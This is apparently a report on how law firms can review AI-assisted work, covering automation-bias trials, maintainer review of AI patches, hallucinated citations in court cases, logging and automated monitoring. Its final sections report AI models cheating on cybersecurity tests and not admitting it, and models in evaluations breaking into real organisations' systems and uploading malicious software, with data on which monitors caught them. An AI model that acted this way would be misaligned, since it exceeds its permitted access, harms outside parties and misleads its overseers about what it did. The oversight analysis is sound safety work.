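Warnings about particular cases may work better than general advice to be careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this on 72 AI-trained physicians. They evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was averaged from three AI models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial didn't test the two parts of the warning separately, but the traffic light seems the likelier cause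 because it could point physicians to the bad recommendations.

### Maintainers judging finished code

The closest parallel to cold review comes from software, where experienced people judged complete pieces of work they hadn't written. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches (code changes, each meant to fix a known problem). The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch. Most of the patches had already passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark.

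Even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were, they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style or project conventions, but in others the patch didn't fix the problem or broke other code. The opposite error was rare. METR also had maintainers review AI patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and they would have accepted a patch for only one.

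An automated reader that checks a law firm's files could err in the same direction, passing much of what an experienced solicitor would send back. The share would certainly differ from METR's. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, now more than a year old, and the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets feedback and tries again.

The adjustment for strictness also matters for cold review. METR gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. Some of the rejections may reflect changed standards or the lack of the usual testing tools. But they also suggest that an experienced reviewer's objection is often a matter of judgement, so a law firm that counts every objection as a defect will overstate its defect rate. The firm could copy METR's method by adding some files that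 a panel of partners considers sound to each quarter's sample. If the reviewers object to a third of those, the firm can expect them to object to about a third of the other sound files too. It would need many such files, because with only 47 the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%.

Repairing defective work also takes time. METR (2025) manually reviewed 15 patches from an earlier agent and found that none was ready to use, although the agent often got the core function right. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each patch.

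### Giving the reviewer an AI assistant

If people miss many errors unaided, a firm might give its cold reviewers an AI assistant. The best evidence comes from a Stanford experiment on default judgments, which courts give against people who don't respond to a lawsuit. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues reported it in May 2026 in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*. In the experiment, 66 law students checked debt collection cases against seven legal requirements. Each student had 80 minutes of training, then reviewed 12 case files averaging about 55 pages, with up to ten minutes for each.

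Much of the work in designing such an assistant is making its answers easy to check. This one extracts relevant quotes and tables from the filings, confirms that each appears in the original, and only then writes a recommendation on each requirement, with links to the pages. Students who had it were 25.9% faster per requirement and 5.6% more accurate in relative terms, a rise of 4.9 points from about 88% to 93%.

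Accuracy includes correctly passing sound cases, so it isn't the same as reviewer sensitivity. The table gives the number of defects that each group found, calculated from the rates in the paper. (There were no defects under the seventh requirement, a sworn declaration.)

| Requirement | Defects | Found without AI | Found with AI | Time saved with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of last payment, and whether the lawsuit was in time | 35 | 32 | 34 | 33% |
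| Debtor's address | 24 | 18 | 16 | 31% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 19 | 11 | 18 | 23% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 17 | 14 | 13 | 30% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 9 | 5 | 5 | 19% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7% |

Altogether, students found 81 of 105 defects without AI and 87 with it, so sensitivity rose from 77% to 83%. One requirement accounts for the whole gain, and students with the assistant found slightly fewer defects under two others. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from fewer false alarms, which fell from roughly 150 to 85. This leaves fewer false alarms to investigate, but a firm that mainly wants to find more defects should expect a smaller improvement than in the headline figures.

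The time savings may matter more. If the invented law firm's reviewers took 25.9% less time per file, they could read 67 files instead of 50 in the same 75 hours. If 1% of matters were defective, and using the students' two sensitivities, the chance of at least one finding would rise from 32% to 43%. This assumes that the savings carry over to a solicitor's judgement of a whole file, which is doubtful. The students saved most time where they had to search many pages for a specific fact. An assistant would probably be more useful for finding every repair obligation in a lease than for deciding whether the advice was good.

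The students without AI also did surprisingly well. They rejected 79% of the requests with the most serious defects, those that should have prevented a judgment altogether. In a random sample of 100 requests, the court had rejected none on these grounds, although six had such defects. Both groups of students used an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacked, and Worledge and colleagues suggest that this may have helped. The students also had more time, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the checklist. But a checklist costs almost nothing, and a firm should probably introduce one before it buys an AI assistant.

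Worledge and colleagues warn that people who use the assistant for weeks or months may come to rely on it too much, and they plan a year-long study at the court. Four hours may be too short for a reviewer to get used to an assistant that is usually right.

The court experiment is also difficult to apply to AI-assisted matters because its assistant checked filings from debt collection companies. In a firm, the assistant would often check another AI's work, and the two might make the same mistakes. The traffic lights in the physicians' trial came from three different families of model, which should reduce this risk. But the trial didn't really test this, because the researchers chose the errors and the other models had no particular reason to share them.

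A firm that tests its assistant only on planted errors could get the same false reassurance. If the assistant caught 80% of the errors that staff invented but only 30% of the drafting agent's own errors, the firm would wrongly believe that it caught 80% of the agent's errors. The firm should therefore also test the assistant on real defects that people have found in earlier files, ideally without the assistant's help. It also shouldn't let the agent revise each draft until the assistant stops objecting and then count the assistant's approval as a review, because any defects left are ones the assistant can't detect.

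The reviewer's opinion can also bias the assistant's. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway. A cold reviewer who wants the assistant's opinion should ask for it before giving her own.

### Whether the prospect of review changes behaviour

Review might also prevent errors, if people take more care when they know that someone may check their work. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. He told officials in randomly selected villages that the government would definitely audit their project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4%.

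After the villages finished building, engineers dug samples from the roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken compared these estimates with what each village said it had spent. On average, about 28% of the money was missing in the ordinary villages and 19% in those that expected an audit. He estimates that expecting an audit reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, although his estimates range from five to nine depending on the statistical method, and the smallest isn't statistically significant.

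Olken found no significant difference between villages audited both during and after construction and those audited only afterwards. The reduction therefore seems to have come from the threat of an audit rather than from the auditors' corrections. This is encouraging for cold review, which can't correct a document before it goes out.

Yet nearly 20% of the money was still missing in villages that were certain to have an audit. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts or a badly kept ledger, which might embarrass an official but didn't prove theft. Criminal prosecutions were rare. But the auditors read their results aloud at a public meeting, and the audits had the strongest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, with only about 6% of the money missing in those villages.

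The deterrent effect of review depends on the chance of getting caught multiplied by the consequence. For a cold review, the first part is itself a product. Suppose a solicitor approves an agent's draft without reading it. The law firm samples 2.5% of files, perhaps one unread draft in ten is defective, and the reviewer notices 70% of defects:

0.025 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.00175

This is about one chance in 570. If skipping the draft saves her half an hour, getting caught would have to be as bad for her as losing about 286 hours before the review alone gave her a reason to read it. If a solicitor approved 80 drafts in a year without reading any, there would be a 13% chance that the review found a defect in at least one of them.

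Most solicitors have better reasons to read a draft than fear of a reviewer, and the calculation suggests that a 2.5% sample adds little to them. Olken's experiment doesn't contradict this. He found that raising a low rate to certainty works, which doesn't show that a low rate works by itself. The firm's rate of review is close to the 4% in his comparison group, where more than a quarter of the money went missing.

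The firm can make the threat more credible without reading more files. It could require solicitors to write a short note of what they checked on each AI-assisted matter, and have the reviewer compare the note with the sources. The reviewer could then catch an approval made without proper checks even if the draft happened to be sound. If the reviewer noticed 70% of such approvals in the files they read, the chance of getting caught would rise tenfold, to about one in 57. The firm could also guarantee to review at least one file from every solicitor each quarter, without revealing which.

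Harsher consequences are riskier because people may shift their misconduct to where reviewers don't look. In Olken's villages, officials who expected an audit gave more of the paid work to relatives, a practice the auditors didn't examine. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get work on the project than in other villages. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence that officials replaced one form of corruption with another, though there can be innocent reasons for hiring relatives. A solicitor who fears the review of AI-assisted matters could similarly use a chatbot privately and leave no record, which would keep the matter out of the sampling frame.

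A Danish tax experiment helps explain which behaviour the threat of review can change. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied over 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. People hid almost none of the income that employers and banks also reported to the authority, but they hid a substantial share of the income that only they reported. Past audits and threatening letters led them to declare more of this self-reported income, but had no effect on how much they declared of the income that employers and banks also reported.

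In an AI-assisted matter, the log records which documents the agent received and who approved the draft, much as an employer or bank reports a taxpayer's income, so nobody gains much by lying about those facts. Whether the solicitor read the draft carefully is more like self-reported income, and the prospect of review could make a difference there.

### What changes when an agent does the work

These findings all concern people. An agent won't draft more carefully unless somebody changes its instructions, tools or training. A firm could warn the agent in its instructions that a solicitor may review its work. This might help, but as with any new instruction, the firm would have to test whether the drafts improved.

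The deterrent effect therefore depends on a person checking the agent's work before it reaches the client. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 10% of drafts and solicitors catch half of them, so 5% of documents go out with a mistake. If the prospect of review led solicitors to catch 65%, the rate would fall to 3.5%. Where the agent sends documents by itself, the rate would stay at 10%. In those matters, cold review can only change the behaviour of the people who configure and supervise the agent, so the firm should make clear whose work a finding reflects.

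The prospect of review can improve checking only up to a point, even where a person checks every draft. The physicians who missed most of the errors in patient messages knew that researchers would look at their answers. They had little to lose by being wrong, but many may have tried and still not noticed the errors, in which case a stronger threat wouldn't have helped.

None of these experiments tested the whole arrangement in a firm by randomly assigning cold review to some teams and not others. Such a trial is possible but would have to be large. To distinguish a defect rate of 5% from 3.5% with reasonable confidence, the firm would have to grade about 2,800 files in each group, more than it produces in a quarter.

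An experiment with planted errors would need far fewer files. The firm could tell half of its teams that it will review their AI-assisted matters, put known defects into some of both groups' drafts before solicitors approve them, and block those drafts from reaching clients. About 170 such drafts in each group would be enough to detect a difference between solicitors catching 65% of the defects in one group and 50% in the other. The firm would need somewhat more if each solicitor received several, because one person's results tend to be alike.

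## AI errors that left firms and how they were found

A firm can plant errors to measure how many mistakes its checks miss, but this doesn't show who notices a real mistake after the work has gone out, or how long that takes. The best evidence on this comes from court judgments and published letters about professional work that went wrong in 2025 and 2026. In the four cases with the fullest records, an opponent, a judge or an academic noticed the error before the firm did.

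### Citations that somebody looked up

In August 2024 a homeless man took Haringey council in London to court for failing to give him temporary housing. His barrister, who was still in training, set out his case in a document citing five court decisions that don't exist. She also wrote that the law required the council to house him while it reviewed its decision, but the law only allows this. According to the High Court's *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the first of two judgments on the episode, the council missed its deadlines and largely ignored the case until February 2025, when a new employee arrived and asked for copies of the decisions.

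Haringey Law Centre, the charity that had instructed the barrister, didn't check citations from barristers. According to the second judgment, the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), its staff hadn't imagined that a barrister would cite cases that don't exist. When the council complained, the Law Centre sent a reply the barrister had drafted, which referred to "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered her and the Law Centre to pay the council £2,000 each, and the court referred her and the supervising solicitor to their regulators.

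In *Ayinde*, the barrister denied using AI, and the court didn't decide whether she had. It thought she had either invented the cases deliberately or used AI and denied it untruthfully. *Ayinde* is therefore a case of suspected AI use, although lawyers often cite it as a proven one.

Two details matter for anyone designing a file review. First, the council's initial letter complained only about the missing cases. Its second letter, two weeks later, also pointed out the mistake about the council's duty, which was arguably more serious. An invented citation is easy to prove, and it gives a reader good reason to distrust the text around it. Second, the barrister's documents in another case also cited nonexistent decisions, according to the colleague who replaced her at a hearing in April 2025 and told the judge. Later that month the barrister deleted her research list on the advice of a senior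 member of her chambers, so nobody could use it to trace where the cases had come from.

The same court dealt with an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank. The claimant had researched the law with public AI tools, among other sources, and his solicitor passed the results to the court unchecked. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that don't exist. One of the fake cases was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers, and she noticed the problem herself.

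### Policies, training and approvals that didn't stop the error

Haringey Law Centre, an overstretched charity, had no rule about checking citations. Pinsent Masons, a large law firm, had a written AI policy that warned staff that AI could fabricate believable output and required a suitably qualified person to check client work produced with AI. The High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026) describes what went wrong at Pinsent Masons despite this policy.

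The firm had made a routine, uncontested application to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to other practitioners. On 20 March 2026 the judge asked what power he had to release the outgoing liquidator from liability. A junior solicitor put the question to an AI program that the firm was piloting. The program produced the text of a rule that granted this power, but the real rule with that number is about who may apply.

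The junior sent a draft letter quoting the invented rule to a partner and a senior associate shortly after noon on 30 March. The partner approved it at 1.10pm. The senior associate gave it only a cursory look because the partner had already checked it, and approved it an hour later. Neither knew that the junior had used AI, and neither looked up the rule.

The program's answers had included at least five warnings to check the wording against the official text. The last came at 2.42pm, and the junior sent the letter nine minutes later.

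The judge discovered the error because he knew that part of the rules and was surprised to hear of a power he had never seen. He wrote to the firm on 14 April, 15 days after the letter. The junior then used the same program to draft an explanation, which presented the invented text as a summary of several real rules. The senior associate approved this too, without referring it to the partner. The judge could not accept the explanation and ordered the lawyers to give evidence. He later wrote that if the firm had given the true reason and apologised, he might have done no more than make sure it covered its clients' costs. The clients moved to another firm. Pinsent Masons agreed to pay their additional costs and reported itself to the SRA.

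Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York firm with more than 900 lawyers, had stricter rules. Its lawyers had to complete two training modules before using AI tools, and the firm tracked and verified completion, according to its letter to a bankruptcy court, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026). The training told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Yet a motion that the firm filed on 9 April 2026 contained invented citations. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that a secondary review missed them. The review also missed other mistakes, which the firm attributed at least partly to people, so it may have been weak for reasons unrelated to AI. The opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors about a week after the filing.

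Buying or building a tool for internal use doesn't remove the risk. Pinsent Masons was piloting its program under firm-wide rules. In another case, a law firm told a federal judge in Wyoming that its internal AI platform had invented the cases in a motion, according to 404 Media's *Lawyers caught citing AI hallucinated cases call it a cautionary tale*.

### What firms found when they looked back

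The clearest example of a firm finding AI errors in its own finished work is the consultancy Deloitte, though an outsider prompted the search. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte A$440,000 for a report on the computer system behind its welfare penalties (Newsday, 2025). The department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse the system's code, but the errors came from smaller tasks at the end of the project. In a letter to the finance department, Deloitte (2025) said its staff had also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations.

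Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that don't exist. Deloitte had trained the team to check AI output against its sources, but its review before release corrected only some of the errors. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). On 22 August, seven weeks after the report's date, a journalist sent questions to Deloitte and the employment department. One supposed author had confirmed that two works credited to her did not exist, according to correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025).

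Deloitte investigated and confirmed that AI had caused the citation errors. It then reviewed the whole report and found further inaccurate output. The journalist also kept finding errors and sent another list on 27 August, this time about court cases, according to further emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). Deloitte's chief risk officer directed the preparation of the corrected version, which also revised the summary of the court case. Deloitte maintained that none of the corrections affected its findings or recommendations.

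Deloitte told the finance department that the client knew what had caused the errors. The client disputed this, saying Deloitte had described them as poorly transcribed citations and had never mentioned AI. It also noted that Deloitte had admitted its team hadn't followed the firm's policy on telling clients about AI, and it asked for its final payment of A$97,587 back. According to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, Deloitte refunded this amount, about 22% of the price. In October Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that it hadn't followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

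Deloitte's staff used a tool that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both now far behind the best models. The case is therefore a poor guide to how often current tools invent references. It is better evidence about review, since trained staff checked the output and still let some invented references through.

Other reviews of past work found fewer problems. Sullivan & Cromwell reread all its filings in the bankruptcy matter and found no further AI errors, though it did find clerical errors and a citation that confused two legal provisions. Butler Snow, an American firm, ran a wider review after one of its lawyers admitted using AI to generate citations that turned out to be false. The firm checked more than 50 court dockets, according to the Alabama Reflector's *Montgomery, Alabama law firm says attorney’s use of AI was ‘isolated event’* (2025). It also hired another law firm, which checked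 more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found none fabricated, according to Law360's *Butler Snow Calls Bogus AI Citations An 'Isolated Event'*.

The result of Butler Snow's review is good evidence that the lawyers involved had no habit of filing invented cases, because a careful reviewer can check whether each cited case exists and should catch nearly all the fakes. But the firm looked only at filings in certain federal courts by lawyers who had worked on the original case, so the result can't rule out AI errors in other lawyers' work or in the firm's private advice to clients.

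### What each control could have done

No court or firm tested what would have happened with different controls. The answers in the table are inferences from the published facts.

| Case, and who found the error | Log | Pre-release check | Quarterly dip sample | Board report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Ayinde*: the opponent, after 23 weeks | Could have settled whether the barrister used AI, but only if it covered her own tools. | Looking up the five cases would have exposed them all. | Could have found the error months before the council did, if it included open cases. | Could have questioned the practice of not checking barristers' citations. |
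| *Cork v Smith*: the judge, after 15 days | Contained the whole story, including the warnings. | Two people approved the letter. Opening the rule would have been enough. | Probably too late for this letter, but could have exposed how the junior used AI. | Could have asked how supervisors checked output from the pilot. |
| Deloitte: an academic, within seven weeks | Software could have compared the references before and after formatting and flagged new titles. | Caught some errors. Looking up every reference would have caught the invented ones. | Too late, because the quarter ended more than five weeks after the journalist's questions. | Could have tracked whether teams told clients about their use of AI. |
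| Sullivan & Cromwell: the opponent, after about a week | Could have identified the filings that needed closer checks. | The citation review missed the errors. Opening every source would have exposed them. | Too late for this motion, but could have revealed that citation reviews were weak. | Training figures would have looked perfect. |

Looking up every citation before release is the best of these controls for catching invented sources. At an assumed three minutes each, checking the 45 citations in the Qatar National Bank case would have taken a little over two hours, and software could do part of the work. Pinsent Masons, Sullivan & Cromwell and Deloitte all let errors out despite having some form of review before release, which suggests that a firm should specify what the checker has to open rather than just ask for a review. The checker could save a copy of each cited passage to the file,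 so that a cold reviewer could later confirm in a few minutes that the check took place.

The logs would have been most useful once someone had raised a question. In *Cork v Smith*, the judge used 59 pages of chat records to reconstruct how the invented rule reached him. If someone at the firm had read those pages on 14 April, the second misleading letter could have been avoided. People also have reasons to hide their use of AI. Gordon Rees, another American firm, admitted that one of its lawyers had lied to a bankruptcy court by denying AI use, and it repaid opposing firms more than $55,000 in legal fees, according to GigaLaw's *Law Firm Admits Attorney Used AI, Created Fake Citations, Lied to Court* (2025). It would make sense for firms to send any challenge to an AI-assisted matter to someone outside the team, who reads the log before anyone replies.

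Software might have prevented the first letter in *Cork v Smith* by searching AI chats for warnings about quotations and alerting a supervisor when a quotation with such a warning appeared in a draft. The AI program first warned about the quotation ten days before the letter went out.

A quarterly dip sample would have done little for the clients in these cases. A false citation starts to do harm as soon as a lawyer files it, because the opponent has to spend time on it and the judge may rely on it. The one possible exception is *Ayinde*, where a review in October 2024 would have come four months before the council's first letter. But the case was still open then, so a review of closed files would have missed it.

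A sample is more likely to expose a habit, like the one the barrister's second case suggests. Suppose a solicitor leaves unchecked AI citations in a fifth of her matters. If her firm reviews one of her matters at random each quarter, it has a 20% chance of opening an affected file in the first quarter and a 59% chance within a year. The reviewer would still have to look up the citations to find any errors.

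Board reports could have helped only if they included the right measure. Sullivan & Cromwell gave AI tools only to lawyers who had finished the training, so a report on the share of users trained would have shown 100% on the day the firm filed the faulty motion. The share of filings in which somebody had opened every cited source would have been much more informative to the partners.

### Forty-two reports, and the errors nobody reports

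The SRA cited *Ayinde* and *Cork v Smith* in its warning notice of 17 August 2026. Its two main concerns were false information in court papers and other documents, and staff entering client information into AI tools without proper safeguards. Senior judges had told the SRA about possible breaches, and some solicitors had reported themselves. The SRA warned that supervisors may also be in breach if false citations reach a court without adequate review.

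The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) received 42 reports of potential AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to New Law Journal's *SRA sounds warning over AI misuse as reports & investigations mount*. The Law Gazette reports that a number of investigations into inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality are still going on.

An error rate can't be calculated from these 42 reports, because some may turn out to be unfounded and nobody has published the number of AI-assisted matters they came from. To illustrate with invented figures, if solicitors handled a million such matters in the period, there was one report for about every 24,000. If 1% of those matters contained a serious error, there were 10,000 errors, and the reports would cover at most 0.4% of them. A firm can't judge from the count of 42 whether the million or the 1% is anywhere near the truth. A rise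 in reports next year could simply mean that judges and opponents had become more suspicious.

The published cases are skewed towards errors that opponents can check in public and have a financial reason to look for. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an American case in which the court made the plaintiff's lawyers and their firms pay for the work of identifying their fabricated citations. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that in *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar*, an English case, the suspicion of AI use again came from the other side.

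Private advice has no such audience. If a solicitor's letter omits a tenant's duty to repair the roof, the landlord has no reason to mention it. The tenant may find out years later, and may never learn that an AI agent summarised the lease. Even court papers can escape scrutiny when nobody opposes them. Judges deal with applications like the one in *Cork v Smith* as routine paperwork, but the judge in that case was checking the answer to a question he had asked. Confidentiality breaches are also hard to see from outside. The tribunal decision that the SRA cites on such breaches mainly concerned false citations.

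So firms can largely prevent the most common kind of error in the public record by looking up every source. Cold review is more useful against omissions and poor reasoning, which take a skilled reader to detect, but these cases contain little evidence about how often reviewers find them.

Errors that controls catch are mostly missing from the record as well. When a reviewer finds an invented case in a draft, she deletes it and no judge hears about it. Deloitte disclosed that its first review had corrected some of the AI's errors, but only in a letter explaining why others had got through. None of these cases came to light through a cold review, but that is only weak evidence against the practice, because a firm that found an error this way and quietly corrected it would have little reason to publish the fact. Some of the solicitors who reported themselves to the SRA may have found their mistakes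 in a file review, but the SRA doesn't say how they found them.

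## What logging alone catches and what each control costs

In *Cork v Smith*, the judge could trace the invented rule through the chat records, while in *Ayinde* the barrister had deleted her research list. This is a strong argument for keeping logs. A firm can review old files later, but it can't go back and record what its agent did.

Rerunning the agent on the same papers is a poor substitute, because its output varies and the model may have changed. Mushahwar and Wagner (2026) warn in *AI Governance Is Not Policy. It Is Infrastructure* that a vendor's update can instantly change how every application built on a model behaves, without notice to the organisations that depend on it.

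Logging also covers every matter and costs almost nothing per matter. If an average matter's log takes up five megabytes, the invented law firm's 2,000 matters produce ten gigabytes a quarter, and an ordinary laptop could hold six years of logs. By contrast, a solicitor takes 90 minutes to review a single file.

Cold review also depends on the log, both for the sampling frame and for the look-back. If a reviewer finds the old liability clause and the firm has no log, someone has to open all 2,000 files. At five minutes each, that takes 167 hours, more than twice as long as the review that found the clause. With version numbers in the log, the search takes minutes, so a single look-back could justify a year of logging.

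### What a useful log contains

A log that records only who used the agent and when is cheap but nearly useless for this purpose. The table lists what the firm would need, using the wholesaler's contract as an example. A *tool call* is the agent's request to other software, such as to open a file.

| Entry | In the wholesaler's matter | What the firm can learn from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | The solicitor's instruction and the papers that came with it | Whether a mistake came from missing or incorrect papers |
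| Sources | The old liability clause and its version number | Which other contracts contain the same clause |
| Tool calls | A search of the precedent bank, and the email of 9 March | What the agent did, which may differ from its own description |
| Versions | The model, prompt and template in use that day | Whether a fault began with an update |
| Outputs | Every draft, as well as the final contract | The step at which the error appeared |
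| Approvals | The solicitor's name, the time, and the draft she approved | Who allowed the email, and how long after the draft arrived |

Mushahwar and Wagner, who advise companies on data and security incidents, want a record of every action an agent takes, linked to the specific account the agent logs in with and a named human supervisor. This matters more as agents start to work together. Walker describes how one agent can now retrieve and analyse a document, pass the result to a second agent and trigger a further action with no person involved. If both agents use the same account, no one can tell from the log which of them took that action.

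They also suggest a written register listing each agent, the actions it may take and the person accountable for it. Software could compare the register with the log every night and report any agent that acted outside its permissions.

Buyers should check what a product records. At a legal technology fair, a vendor that advertised "Responsible AI" was asked how its platform enforced its data policies. Its representative brought up a PDF of an ethics charter and a list of user logins.

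### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging rules apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logging must cover events relevant to identifying risks and major modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. A provider of another high-risk system could arguably comply without recording the version of every source the system used.

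Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, deployers must also monitor how the system operates, following the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it. Keeping logs and monitoring the system are therefore separate duties under the Act, though it doesn't specify how many outputs a person should read.

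None of these duties applies yet. A regulation of 8 July 2026, published in the EU's EUR-Lex legal database, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, Annex III includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. Systems already on the market before those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

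Software that ranks job applicants in the EU is probably high-risk under the Act, but an agent that drafts commercial contracts probably is not. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for professional work, though firms outside the Act may be tempted to copy it. The conveyancing firm in the SRA's case study would have had to look back more than five years, and clients in England generally have at least six years to sue for negligence.

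A long retention period helps only if somebody can find the records. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* before the postponement. According to the article, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover the AI systems in question and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs. A firm can test this by asking a member of staff to produce the full log of a randomly chosen matter from last year.

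### Evidence that nobody read

The log of the café owner's matter could show that the agent opened the lease schedule containing the tenant's duty to repair the roof. It would contain the same entry whether the agent understood the clause or skipped it. Somebody still has to compare the letter with the lease to find that the letter omits the duty.

The agent's own account of its work is also weak evidence of what it did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each. The models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked afterwards, the models both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, as Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to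 admit it* (2026) reports. An agent has fewer reasons to cheat when drafting a contract than when solving a hacking puzzle, but its log entry saying it checked a clause still shouldn't count as proof that it did.

Logs often contain clear evidence of a problem for months before anybody looks. This pattern is much older than AI. In Verizon's 2010 report on data breaches, 86% of victims had evidence of the breach in their log files, yet outsiders discovered 61% of the breaches.

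The best recent example comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In several cybersecurity tests, Claude had to retrieve a secret text from a target machine. According to the instructions, it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours and left a full transcript.

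Anthropic looked for such cases only after its competitor OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents found in a review of old transcripts. The review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, according to Anthropic's September assessment of the incidents. An AI agent searched the transcripts but missed a group from tests that also had internet access. Staff found this group in August while collecting records for METR's planned independent investigation. The group contained a fourth incident, from January.

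The old records revealed the incidents, but the January one had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The first search missed it because the relevant transcripts weren't included, much as a dip sample misses a matter outside the sampling frame.

Reading a log closely doesn't guarantee the right conclusion either. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as its written reasoning repeatedly stated. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from its written reasoning alone. A partner who asks why an agent left out a clause could make the same mistake by accepting the agent's explanation.

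### Software that reads every file

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

People couldn't have done this, because reading even the 9.2 million transcripts at a minute each would have taken over 150,000 hours. A random sample would almost certainly have failed too. The first three incidents involved six runs among 141,000 transcripts, so a sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of those runs. For rare and serious events that leave a recognisable trace, an automated reader is better than a random sample.

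Its other advantage is speed. The invented firm could run a reader over each matter overnight and learn of the old liability clause on 10 March, six weeks earlier than in the original story. A reader can also check an action before the agent takes it. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, a model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it, and only a check before the upload would have protected them all.

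Reviewing every file produces false alarms. The reader in the earlier calculation catches 80% of defective files and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Suppose a solicitor needs 20 minutes to check each flag.

| Share of the 2,000 matters defective | Defective matters flagged | False alarms | Hours spent checking flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 80 | 95 | 58 |
| 1% | 16 | 99 | 38 |
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 100 | 34 |

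In the last row, the solicitor reads about 60 false alarms for every real defect and might naturally start dismissing flags after a glance. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where monitors flagged faulty training environments (the tasks on which a model practises) faster than staff could deal with them, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Staff wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so the faulty environments stayed in use for longer. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

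Firms may also leave a reader switched off if it raises too many alarms. Anthropic's filters against hacking would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July, but it doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests because they flag too much legitimate work. A law firm would have a similar problem with a reader that flagged every unusual liability clause, since negotiating those clauses is a large part of commercial solicitors' work.

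### What automated readers miss

Anthropic tested whether two other monitors would have caught the same three incidents. One is the filter in its coding product, which checks each action before the agent takes it. The other reads transcripts afterwards, as a law firm's automated reader would.

| Incident | Share of actions the filter would have blocked | Whether the later reading would have raised a flag |
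| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 uploads malicious software to PyPI | 66% | Probably not, because it flagged only about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company that shares a name with its fictional target | 55% | Yes, on about half of the actions during the attack |
| An internal research model breaks into an unrelated organisation's system | 7% | Yes, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused |

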